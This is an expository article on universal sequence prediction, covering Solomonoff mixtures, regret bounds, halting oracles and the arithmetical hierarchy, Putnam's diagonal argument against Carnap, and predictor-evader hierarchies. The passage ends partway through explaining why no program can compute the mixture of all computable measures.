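# Universal predictors, halting oracles and the sequences that defeat them

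## Predicting a sequence bit by bit, and what an oracle adds

Sequence prediction means forecasting the next item of a series from the items so far. A universal predictor is a rule that learns to forecast every sequence in a wide class, such as all sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can print. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known one in 1964. Universal prediction belongs to both computer science and the philosophy of induction, which asks what could justify expecting the future to follow the patterns of the past. For each universal predictor, one can build a sequence that it never learns to predict. A stronger predictor, with access to an imagined device called an oracle, can learn that sequence, but there is another sequence that the stronger predictor never learns.

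### The prediction game

A predictor receives bits one at a time and, before each one, gives the probability that it will be a 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor as a function from finite strings of bits to probability distributions over the next bit, so it gives a prediction for every possible past, including pasts that never happen. The definition allows the bits to come from any source, such as a coin, a program, or an opponent who has read the predictor's code.

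The usual score is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was 0. The losses add up over the sequence. Regret is one predictor's total log loss minus another's on the same sequence, so it can be negative and depends on which predictor is used for comparison. On 010101…, a predictor that always gives probability 1/2 loses 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. A predictor that expects alternating bits with certainty loses none, so the first predictor's regret against the second is 1,000 bits.

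It is often easier to work with whole strings than with single forecasts. A probability measure μ on infinite sequences gives each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit continuations add up to its own, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The uniform measure, which describes fair coin tosses, gives every string of length t the probability 2^(−t). A deterministic measure puts all its probability on one sequence, so learning a fixed sequence is a special case of learning a measure.

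A measure becomes a predictor by conditioning. After the string x, the forecast for a 1 is

μ(1 | x) = μ(x1) / μ(x).

Conversely, multiplying the probabilities a predictor gives to the successive bits of x gives back μ(x). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the predictor's total log loss on x is −log₂ μ(x). After a string of probability zero, the next forecast is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, says the predictor would "go into a coma".

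### Mixtures and the dominance bound

Suppose there is a list of measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, finite or infinite, and no way of knowing which of them will forecast best. A mixture gives each one a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The mixture's regret against any member is at most minus the log of that member's weight. The proof takes two lines:

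ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x), since the sum contains this term and no other term is negative;

regret = log₂ [μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ log₂ [μᵢ(x) / wᵢμᵢ(x)] = −log₂ wᵢ.

(If μᵢ(x) is zero, the member's own loss is infinite, so there is nothing to prove.) The inequality in the first line is called dominance. One measure dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Hutter (*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, 2007) calls dominance the most important property of the mixture, and nearly every positive result about universal predictors depends on it.

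A member with weight 1/1024, or 2^(−10), can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits, however much data arrives. For example, consider a mixture whose members are the 1,024 sequences that repeat a ten-bit block forever, all with equal weight. Half the members predict that the first bit is 0 and half predict 1, so the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to each and loses 1 bit. That bit rules out half the members. The same happens at each of the first ten steps, after which one member remains and the mixture predicts every later bit with certainty. Its total loss is exactly 10 bits, so the general bound can't be improved.

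When the members are less clear-cut than these, their shares of the mixture change gradually. After the string x, member i's share is proportional to wᵢμᵢ(x), its starting weight times the probability it gave to x. The mixture's next forecast is the average of the members' forecasts, weighted by these shares. The shares follow Bayes' rule, with the starting weights as the prior.

Dominance has to hold on every string, including those the mixture makes very improbable. Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a predictor that is close to the mixture only on average can lose the protection dominance gives. Their study was prompted by the idea that neural networks trained on many tasks approximate such mixtures. Their construction adapts easily to the ten-bit blocks. Suppose a predictor copies the mixture, except that after one particular ten-bit opening it assigns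 probability 1/2 to each of the next 1,024 bits. Only one sequence in 1,024 opens that way, so the average extra loss is one bit, but if that block is the true one, the extra loss is 1,024 bits. Li and Teng prove that, in general, an average excess loss of η bits can lead to an excess squared forecast error of order η/w on a member with weight w, but no worse.

### When the forecasts converge

Low regret concerns a predictor's total loss. If a member of the mixture generates the data, dominance also ensures that the individual forecasts become accurate.

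Suppose the true sequence comes from a deterministic member with weight w. As the sequence unfolds, the probability that ξ gives to the string so far never rises, and by dominance it never falls below w, so it converges to a positive number. The forecast for the next true bit is the ratio of each value to the one before, so it must approach 1. Hutter also shows that the amounts by which these forecasts fall short of 1, added up over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most the natural logarithm of 1/w. For a weight of 1/1024, that is about 6.93, so ξ can give the true bit a probability below 0.99 fewer than 700 times, although nobody can say in advance when.

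If the member μ is a random source, the forecasts should approach its probabilities, not the bits themselves. They do so with probability 1 under μ, which Sterkenburg derives from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The squared differences between the forecast probabilities and μ's, summed over all time and both possible bits, total at most ln(1/w) in expectation. This follows directly from the inequalities that Li and Teng collect.

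The regret bound holds for every sequence, however it was produced, but convergence is guaranteed only if the source belongs to the assumed class. Sterkenburg finds this condition hard to evaluate when the class is "everything computable", because it amounts to assuming that nature produces only computable data. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that statisticians are restricted to what is computable but nature, as far as Schervish knows, is not. A regret bound against all the methods statisticians could use requires only the weaker assumption that those methods are computable. To interpret either guarantee, one needs to know exactly what "computable" rules out.

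### Programs and the halting problem

The standard definition uses Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited memory tape. Alan Turing introduced them to prove that a certain problem in the foundations of mathematics has no general method of solution. The logician Alonzo Church named them in a 1937 review, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. A sequence is computable if some program, given any number t, prints the t-th bit and stops. A measure is computable if some program, given any string and any permitted error, prints the string's probability to within that error.

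Programs are finite texts, so we can number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. There are therefore only countably many computable sequences and computable measures, and a mixture can give each one a positive weight without the total exceeding 1, for example 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. This does not establish whether any program could compute the mixture.

Some well-defined questions have answers that no program can compute. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops on that input. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then we could use H to write a program G that takes a number x, runs forever if program number x stops on input x, and stops otherwise. G is itself a program, so it has a number, say j. On input j, G stops exactly if program j does not stop on input j. But program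 j is G, so G stops exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, and therefore H cannot exist.

Running a program that stops will eventually show that it stops, but no amount of waiting can show that a program that is still running will never stop, because it might stop at the next step.

### Oracles and jumps

In 1939 Turing asked what a machine could do if it were given such answers without having to compute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes his oracle machine as an ordinary Turing machine with an additional read-only tape, which holds the answers to all questions of one fixed kind. The machine can look up an answer in a single step. The halting oracle, written 0′ and read "zero-jump", holds the answers to the halting problem. Theorists use it to measure how far something is from being computable, and nobody proposes to build one.

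A machine with the halting oracle can answer any question of the form "does this search ever succeed?" It writes a program that runs the search and stops only on success, then uses the oracle to check whether the program stops. Many famous mathematical statements can be put in this form. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false if and only if a program that searches for a counterexample stops.

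But machines with the halting oracle, 0′, cannot solve their own halting problem. The proof is the one above, with every machine given the same oracle. Logicians call this relativising the proof. The halting oracle for machines that use 0′ is 0″, which is strictly stronger than 0′. The step from an oracle to the halting oracle for machines that use it is called the jump, and 0^(n) is the result of n jumps starting from no oracle. Each oracle in this sequence solves problems that no earlier one can.

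The arithmetical hierarchy correspondingly sorts questions by how many times their statement has to alternate between "there is" and "for every" before reaching a part that a program can check.

| Level | Example question about a program | The question spelled out | Jumps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it stop on input 7? | There is a step by which it has stopped. | one: 0′ |
| 2 | Does it stop on every input? | For every input there is a step by which it has stopped. | two: 0″ |
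| 3 | Does it stop on all inputs except finitely many? | There is a number such that for every larger input there is a step by which it has stopped. | three: 0^(3) |

The question of whether a program stops on every input shows why an extra alternation requires an extra jump. With 0′, one can go through the inputs in order and check whether the program stops on each. This search ends if it reaches an input on which the program doesn't stop, and otherwise runs forever without settling the question. Whether the search ends is a halting question about a machine that uses 0′, so 0″ can decide it. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Supplement to Recursive Functions*, place the question about every input at the second level, along with the question of whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs.

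Emil Post proved the general correspondence in the 1940s. The oracle 0^(n) answers every question of level n, and fewer than n jumps cannot answer them all. Post's theorem also covers questions between two levels. If one can write both a question and its negation with n + 1 alternating phrases, starting with "there is", n jumps are enough to answer it.

### Approximation from below and approximation in the limit

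Universal predictors rely heavily on two kinds of access to a quantity that are weaker than computing it with a program but still let a program approximate it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places both in the arithmetical hierarchy.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can print an endless list of guesses that never decrease and that approach the true value. For example, a program can keep a total that starts at zero while it runs all programs side by side, a few steps of each at a time. It adds 1/2 when program 0 stops, 1/4 when program 1 stops, 1/8 when program 2 stops, and so on. The total approaches a fixed number between 0 and 1. No one can tell how much the total will still grow, because a program that has run for a very long time may still stop. Anyone who knew the number's binary digits could solve the halting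 problem, because each digit records whether a particular program stops.

A quantity is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses that settle on the true value, though they may move up and down on the way. The answer to "does this program stop?" is a simple case. The procedure guesses "no" for as long as the program runs and changes to "yes" if it stops, so the guess changes at most once and the final guess is always right. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any point for a provisional answer. The answer will be close to correct if the procedure runs long enough, but the user does not know how long that is.

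Forecasts can easily fall into this weaker category. A forecast is a ratio, μ(x1)/μ(x), and if a program can only approximate the numerator and denominator from below, the ratio may rise or fall each time one of the approximations improves. This is true of Solomonoff's predictor, which comes from a lower semicomputable semimeasure. A semimeasure is like a measure except that the probabilities of a string's two continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string.

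Being limit computable is equivalent to being computable with a halting oracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result, known as the Limit Lemma, to Joseph Shoenfield in 1959. The argument is short for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a program's guesses eventually settle. After each guess, we can use the halting oracle to check whether a search for a later change would ever succeed. Once the answer is no, the current guess is final. Conversely, if a machine uses the halting oracle, we can replace the oracle with a list of the programs that have stopped so far and keep rerunning the machine as the list grows. A computation that finishes consults the oracle only finitely often, so eventually the list is right about every program involved in those queries and the output stops changing. At this first level, the oracle therefore adds only the knowledge that a guess is final,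 since an ordinary program would eventually reach the same guess.

### Three ways to defeat a predictor

A claim that some sequence defeats a predictor may mean any of three things.

A sequence can defeat a predictor in three senses. The first is wrong guesses, where the predictor guesses 1 if its probability for a 1 is above one half, and 0 otherwise. Leike and Hutter use a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of this guess, so every guess is wrong. The second is non-convergence, where the probability of the true next bit does not approach 1. The third is unbounded regret, where some rival predictor's lead in log loss eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

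If a predictor guesses wrong at every step, it never gives the true bit a probability above one half, so it does not converge. Its loss is also at least 1 bit per step, so its regret is unbounded against any predictor whose total loss on the sequence stays bounded. Neither converse holds. A predictor that always gives the true bit a probability of 0.6 never guesses wrong, yet it does not converge, and every thousand steps it loses about 737 bits more than one that gives each true bit a probability of 1.

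Regret can grow without limit even while the forecasts converge. Laplace's rule of succession, a classical predictor, assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1 after seeing k ones in n bits. On the sequence 1111… its forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards 1. Their product after n bits is 1/(n + 1), so the loss is log₂(n + 1) bits, which is 10 bits after 1,023 ones and about 20 after a million. A predictor that always forecasts a 1 with certainty has zero loss on this sequence, so the regret relative to it keeps growing, though very slowly.

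A predictor can also have bounded regret without converging. Sterkenburg warns that a mixture need not converge on a sequence just because one of its members does. For example, suppose a mixture gives half its initial weight to Laplace's rule and half to a predictor that assigns probability 1 to a 1 at every step except the powers of four (4, 16, 64 and so on), where it assigns 1/2. On the sequence 1111…, the second predictor's loss is only about half that of Laplace's rule, so almost all the weight shifts to it. The mixture's forecast therefore drops back to nearly 1/2 at every power of four, and is about 0.51 at step 1,024. This means the mixture never converges, even though Laplace's rule does. Its regret against either member is still never more than 1 bit.

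Whether unbounded regret counts against a predictor also depends on which rivals it is compared with. For any sequence, even a record of fair coin flips, some function gives every bit with certainty, and almost any predictor does far worse than that function. The comparison is meaningful when the rival belongs to a stated class, such as the predictors that a program can run, or those that a program can run with 0′. Leike and Hutter's sequence is damaging because it allows such a rival. Each bit depends only on the predictor's forecast given the earlier bits, so any oracle that can be used to compute those forecasts exactly can also be used to compute the sequence, and with it a rival that incurs no loss.

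## A computable predictor and the computable sequence that defeats it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any program that produces a forecast for every possible past, one can write a second program that prints a sequence on which the first does no better than a coin toss. Neither program needs an oracle. Putnam directed the proof against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces a tradition of learning theory to Putnam's work and to a 1967 paper by Mark Gold.

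### Carnap's inductive logic and Putnam's two conditions

Deductive logic settles whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Carnap wanted a similar theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis that it does not prove. In *On Inductive Logic*, he separates two meanings of "probability". One is a logical relation between two sentences, which he also calls the degree of confirmation. If some evidence confirms a hypothesis to degree 3/5, a person who has only that evidence would be unreasonable to bet on the hypothesis at odds above 3 to 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap held that inductive inference is nothing but determining a degree of confirmation.

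A definition of degree of confirmation is also a rule for prediction. Suppose the nth bit of a sequence is 1 if the nth object examined is red and 0 otherwise. The degree to which the observations so far confirm "the next object is red" is then the forecast that the next bit is 1, so choosing a definition fixes every forecast in advance.

Putnam concluded that Carnap was in effect designing a machine. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* quotes a radio talk in which Putnam said that a machine following the one correct degree of confirmation would be a "cleverest possible learning machine". Carnap was hesitant about an inductive machine, though in places he came close to endorsing it, so Putnam was criticising Carnap's programme as he read it. In the essay that contains the proof, reprinted as *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive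 logic* (1979), Putnam rejected only the attempt to define a quantitative degree of confirmation, not the wider search for a precise account of scientific inference.

Putnam set two conditions that an adequate definition would have to meet. In the simple form that Sterkenburg gives them, they are:

- **Learning.** On every computable sequence, the probability that the predictor gives to the true next bit converges to 1.
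- **Computability.** Some program computes the predictor's forecasts.

The argument for the learning condition is that scientists' actual methods would sooner or later detect any computable pattern, so a reconstruction of those methods should too. For this condition, Putnam required only that the probability of the true next bit eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. The argument for the computability condition is that a rule nobody could carry out would not be a method.

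### The proof

Given any program p that meets the computability condition, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. We run p on the empty string to get its forecast for the first bit, and choose a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. One always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. We then run p on that one-bit string, choose the second bit in the same way, and continue forever.

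Every step of this procedure finishes, because p produces a forecast for every string, so the sequence it prints is computable. But p never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the learning condition, even in Putnam's weaker form. After t steps, p's regret against a predictor that runs this procedure is at least t bits.

If p can only approximate its forecasts, though to any requested accuracy, we may not be able to tell at any finite accuracy whether a forecast is exactly 1/2. We can still build the sequence by computing each forecast to within 0.01 and choosing a bit that appears no more likely than the other. The true bit then never gets a probability above 0.51, so p still does not converge, and it loses at least 0.97 bits per step.

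The reasoning resembles the halting-problem proof, but that proof shows that the supposed program cannot exist. Here p may be an actual program, and if it is, the same computer can print the sequence that defeats it.

Putnam's own version required only that, for any computable pattern and any point in the sequence, one could compute a number m such that after m more bits that fit the pattern, the forecast for the pattern's next bit exceeds 1/2. This requirement is weaker than having a program for the forecasts. Any computable predictor that meets the learning condition satisfies it, since one can try m = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the forecast exceeds 1/2. Sterkenburg describes the original proof, which Putnam based on Kurt Gödel's diagonal argument, as somewhat involved.

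The weaker requirement still leads to infinitely many wrong predictions, provided a single procedure finds m in every case. The sequence starts with 0s, and we compute how many it takes before the predictor favours another 0. At that point we put a 1, then repeat the process forever, computing a new number of 0s each time. The predictor gives each of these infinitely many 1s a probability below 1/2. Between them it may forecast well for longer and longer stretches, whereas in the simple version it never favours the true bit.

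### Laplace's rule against its adversary

Laplace's rule is easy to run by hand. After k ones in n bits, it forecasts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). If ties go to 0, the procedure above produces the following.

| Step | Forecast for a 1 | Bit chosen | Probability of that bit | Loss (bits) | Total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
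| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.32 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 1.22 | 7.13 |

After an even number of bits, half are 1s, so Laplace's rule gives 0 and 1 equal probability and the next bit is 0. After an odd number, there is one more 0 than 1s, so the rule gives 1 a slightly lower probability and the next bit is 1. The adversarial sequence is therefore 010101…, about the simplest pattern after a constant one. Over the first 1,000 bits, Laplace's rule loses about 1,004.7 bits, which is worse than the 1,000 bits lost by always predicting 1/2. A predictor that follows the pattern exactly loses nothing.

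Laplace's rule fails here because it counts the 1s and ignores their order. A modestly better rule applies Laplace's rule separately to bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1, with a separate count for each. This two-count rule loses only about 19 bits on the first 1,000 bits of 010101…, and its forecasts converge. But it is also a program, so the same procedure, again with ties going to 0, produces a sequence that defeats it: 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever. A rule with four counts, one for each possible pair of preceding bits, learns that sequence but has an adversarial sequence of its own.

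### Carnap's reply and Putnam's alternative

Sterkenburg reports that Carnap had two answers. One was that his published methods did not assume that objects are ordered, so a difficulty about sequences did not apply to them. This defence was weak, since Carnap accepted elsewhere that order matters and planned to extend his system to cover it.

Carnap's other answer was to narrow the learning condition. He was willing to consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of each bit depends on a fixed number of bits immediately before it. Putnam's example of a computable pattern outside this class was a law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam insisted that existing methods could establish it, so any reconstruction of those methods must be able to as well.

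Laplace's rule fails even under this restriction, because 010101… follows a law of finite span, namely that each bit is the opposite of the one before. A better predictor would succeed. A program can list every rule that determines the next bit from the last k bits, first for k = 0, then for k = 1 and so on, and always forecast with the earliest rule on the list that fits all the data so far. Each wrong rule ahead of the right one causes at most one error before it is ruled out, so this computable predictor learns every deterministic law of finite span. The sequence that defeats it is computable but follows no such law. Carnap and Putnam therefore disagreed about which patterns a good method has to learn, and the proof cannot settle that. Putnam seems to have the stronger case on the example itself, since a person who saw 1s at positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 would soon suspect the primes.

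Putnam also argued that the fault lay with degree of confirmation in particular, and that another method could do what it could not. If Carnap's project succeeded, he wrote, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He thought the project left out the invention of theories. In Putnam's alternative, the hypothetico-deductive method, people propose hypotheses over time, and at each moment the method predicts with the earliest proposal that the data have not refuted. If somebody proposes a true computable hypothesis, the method eventually accepts it and never abandons it.

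The argument depends on that last clause. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that the method treats the stream of proposals as an oracle. No program can list all the computable sequences, because from such a list one could compute a new sequence that differs from the first in its first bit, from the second in its second bit, and so on. A stream that eventually includes every computable hypothesis is therefore uncomputable. If the stream is computable, then the method and its stream together form a computable predictor, and the diagonal proof applies to it. A mixture of the kind Carnap could have used would do equally well with access to the same stream. So Putnam's proof holds against every computable method, and he was wrong to think that it reveals a defect specific to Carnap's. Ray Solomonoff, working independently, kept the learning condition and gave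 up full computability.

### Learning the last adversarial sequence

We can repair any computable predictor p so that it learns the sequence x built against it. As long as the data agree with x, the repaired predictor gives the next bit of x a probability of 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5 and so on, so its forecasts on x converge to 1. From the first disagreement onwards it copies p, so it still learns every sequence that p learns. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, make the same observation about a game version of the problem, in which every predictor has a successor that learns at least one more opponent.

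A repair of this kind can be nearly worthless. Patching 010101… into Laplace's rule only memorises that one sequence, and the next adversarial sequence is the same pattern with 10 in front. The two-count rule easily predicts both, and it can learn a whole family of such sequences.

Neither kind of improvement ever produces a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence. Each improved predictor is still a program that always produces a forecast, so the diagonal proof applies to it. A single program can even generate the entire infinite series of repaired predictors, along with the sequence that defeats each one, and forecast with the earliest of those sequences that fits the data. This predictor learns every adversarial sequence in the series, but the diagonal proof applies to it too, so there is a computable sequence that it does not learn.

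### Running time in place of oracles

A single computable predictor can learn a very wide class of sequences if it spends more time on each forecast. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* restates a lemma to this effect that the AI researcher Shane Legg proved in 2006. For any computable, increasing function f, there is a computable predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth bit within f(n) steps.

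After seeing n bits, the predictor runs each program of length up to n within the time limit and keeps those whose output matches the data. It then uses the first remaining program to predict the next bit. A wrong program can cause at most one error, because the error eliminates it. Only finitely many programs come before the right one, so the errors eventually stop.

If f(n) is 2ⁿ, the time limit passes 10¹²⁰ steps at around the 400th bit. That is more elementary operations than the universe can have performed in its history, by the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate. Hibbard infers that this predictor could learn any sequence our universe could generate, but that our universe could not run the predictor.

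A predictor that learns every sequence printable within the time limit f must itself use at least f(n) steps in total, apart from some overhead, for infinitely many n. A program can print a sequence that defeats the predictor by running the predictor on each successive string and picking the bit it does not favour. If this took fewer than f(n) steps for the first n bits, the sequence would fall within the class that the predictor is supposed to learn. The sequence takes about as long to compute as the predictor's forecasts, so a larger time limit allows a predictor to learn the old adversarial sequence but always leaves a new one that it cannot learn.

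Hibbard extends this to a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round they choose a bit at the same time and then see each other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the bits match, and otherwise the evader wins. Ordinary sequence prediction is the special case in which the evader ignores the predictions and prints a fixed sequence. For every computable time limit, Hibbard constructs a predictor that eventually wins every round against every evader within the limit. Flipping that program's output bits gives an evader that eventually wins every round against every predictor within the limit. Hibbard calls the game a computational resources arms race, because a player with enough time to simulate all its possible opponents always wins. But a player that can toss a fair coin wins half the rounds whatever the opponent computes.

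Hibbard also tried the game with small programs that learned from lookup tables. The winner of each round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one, and over a broad range of settings one player ended up with all the memory. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the experiment's rules turn an early lead into a bigger one.

### Measuring a predictor by the evaders it learns

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* turns the arms race between predictors and evaders into a scale. It starts from a list of the primitive recursive functions, the functions a program can compute using only arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. These include almost every function in everyday mathematics. For each m, let f_m(k) be the largest value that any of the first m functions on the list takes on any input up to k. Level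 m contains the evaders whose running time is eventually always below f_m. A predictor's score is the highest m for which it learns every evader in level m.

Hibbard proves that for each finite score, some predictor with a primitive recursive running time reaches it, and that every predictor with such a running time has a finite score. A computable predictor can still get an infinite score if its time limit at step k is one more than the largest value that the first k functions take on inputs up to k. This limit is computable and eventually exceeds every f_m, so the predictor learns the evaders at every level. But a computable evader can beat this predictor by running it and always doing the opposite of what it predicts, so an infinite score does not mean that a predictor can learn every computable evader.

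The original measure rates a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it learns can grow. Alexander and Hibbard separate this idea from the particular way it measures growth, which they consider somewhat arbitrary. They also show that no program can compute the original scores, or even determine which of two predictors scores higher. Suppose predictor A always predicts 1 and predictor B scores higher than A. For any program M, we can define a predictor that predicts 1 until M has stopped and copies B from then on. This predictor scores higher than A if and only if M stops, so a program that compared scores would solve the halting problem.

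They then try other ways of measuring growth. The real numbers turn out to be too few. Suppose a measure gave every function a real number, gave a higher number to any function that eventually stays above another, and had no upper limit. Then one could pick functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … with measures above 0, 1, 2, …. If these functions are all positive, the function whose value at n is f₀(n) + … + fₙ(n) eventually exceeds each of them. Its measure would therefore have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

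Ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers, don't have this problem. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω², ω^ω and beyond. Alexander and Hibbard use two standard hierarchies of functions indexed by ordinals up to ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. In the slow-growing hierarchy, the function at level ω is n, at ω² it is n², and at ω^ω it is nⁿ. In the fast-growing hierarchy, level 1 is 2n, level 2 is n × 2ⁿ, and level ω outgrows every primitive recursive function. The slow hierarchy makes finer distinctions between weak predictors, while the fast one can separate some predictors that all have an infinite score on Hibbard's original scale.

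Another variation replaces scores with overlapping classes. One class contains the predictors that learn every evader whose running time is at most some constant multiple of n², another uses n³ instead, and so on. Alexander and Hibbard also define versions that use the hyperreal and surreal numbers, but these depend on a mathematical object that nobody can explicitly construct, and they describe these versions as even less practical. Under all of these variations, every computable predictor still fails to learn some computable evader.

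### What an axiom system can prove

A predictor with a time limit needs a total function to set that limit, meaning a function whose program stops on every input. Otherwise the predictor might run forever computing the limit. No program can decide for every program whether the function it computes is total, but mathematicians can often prove that a particular function is. Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, build a predictor that uses such proofs.

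Their predictor comes with an axiom system, which it uses to derive theorems one after another. At step n it looks at the first n theorems, collects the functions that they prove total, and takes the largest value of any of these functions at n. This is its time limit for the step. It runs every program of length up to n within the limit, and sorts them as follows:

- It discards a program for good if the program prints a wrong bit.
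- It suspends a program that runs out of time, and gives it no say in the current forecast.
- It takes a suspended program back if the program catches up later, but halves its weight each time this happens.

The predictor combines the remaining programs' forecasts of the next bit in proportion to their weights, which start at 2^(−length). Every step finishes in finite time, so the predictor is computable.

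By the generator-predictor theorem, this predictor learns a sequence if some program prints the sequence and the program's running time eventually stays below some function that the axioms prove total. Such a program is eventually never suspended, so its weight stops falling. The predictor discards some of the programs without such a bound, suspends others forever, and keeps halving the weight of the rest. Very long programs have little combined weight to begin with. The successful programs' share of the weight therefore approaches 1. Zimmermann and Cremers also prove that, from some point on, the predictor gives a probability as close to 1 as desired to the whole of any finite stretch of future bits, not just to single bits.

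Stronger axioms can prove the totality of more functions. RCA₀, the weakest of five systems that logicians use as standard reference points, proves the totality of exactly the primitive recursive functions. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, also proves the totality of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than all of those. The Goodstein function grows faster still, and proving its totality requires stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic.

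The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not imply Zimmermann and Cremers's claim that the predictor based on RCA₀ cannot learn a sequence whose every program needs time on the scale of the Ackermann function. The predictor's time limit outgrows every function that the axioms prove total, so it may allow some programs slower than those the theorem covers, depending on the order in which the axioms' theorems appear.

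Their paper also considers sources with a time limit, calling a sequence synchronous if some program prints it at a bounded average number of steps per bit. The function n² eventually exceeds the running time of every such program, so even RCA₀ is enough to learn all synchronous sequences. Any computable sequence becomes synchronous if its source prints a special signal whenever time passes without a new bit. Learning all synchronous sequences doesn't conflict with Putnam's proof, because an opponent that has to print something every few steps has no time to compute the prediction. But the time limit applies only to the source. If the predictor also took a bounded average number of steps per bit, a program that ran it and printed the opposite bits would be synchronous too, and would defeat it. A predictor that learns all synchronous sequences must therefore be slower than any program that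 prints one, and relying on it means assuming that nature cannot use as much time as the predictor does.

Without the clock, the diagonal proof applies to the predictor of Zimmermann and Cremers whatever its axioms are. Suppose the axioms are those of standard set theory and never prove a function total when it is not. The predictor is computable, so some computable sequence defeats it. By the theorem, set theory cannot prove the totality of any function that bounds the running time of any program for that sequence, although each such program does print every bit. One can add an axiom stating that the program built to print the adversarial sequence always reaches its next bit. If the old axioms are true, so is this one, and the predictor based on the enlarged system learns the sequence. That predictor is also computable, so another computable sequence defeats it, and learning that sequence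 requires a further axiom.

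## The mixture of all computable predictors, and the weakest oracle that can run it

Putnam proved that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, but his proof does not rule out an uncomputable predictor that does. The most direct candidate is a mixture of all computable measures. A machine with a halting oracle can run such a mixture, and so can machines with much weaker oracles.

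### One mixture for everything computable

List all the computable measures as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and give the ith one the weight 2^(−i):

ξ(x) = ½ μ₁(x) + ¼ μ₂(x) + ⅛ μ₃(x) + …

By dominance, ξ's regret against μᵢ is at most i bits on every sequence. The list includes a deterministic measure for each computable sequence, so ξ learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg points out that this mixture is one of several "models" in Solomonoff's 1964 paper, and that Solomonoff already knew no program could compute it.

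The convergence of ξ rests on the assumption that some program can compute the probabilities of the source that generates the data. The data themselves need not be computable. A record of fair coin tosses almost certainly isn't, but the coin's probabilities are, so ξ's forecasts converge to 1/2. Schervish's remark that nature may not share the statistician's limits is therefore a doubt about whether the source's probabilities are computable. If nature used a halting oracle to choose the bits, ξ would not be guaranteed to converge.

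The regret bound needs no such assumption, and Sterkenburg compares it to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does. The mixture ξ comes close to this, because if any computable predictor has a low total loss on a sequence, ξ loses at most a fixed number of bits more. But ξ is not computable, so anyone who counts only computable predictors as methods has to exclude it.

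### Why no program can run it

Since ξ learns every computable sequence, Putnam's proof implies that no program can run it. The difficulty is in listing the computable measures. A program can go through all programs, but many of them get stuck on some string and so compute no measure. Suppose we are adding up ξ(x), and program 17 has run on x for a billion steps without an answer. We may wait forever for it, but leaving it out could drop a measure that belongs in the sum. Whether a program finishes on every string is a second-level question, and answering all such questions requires 0″.

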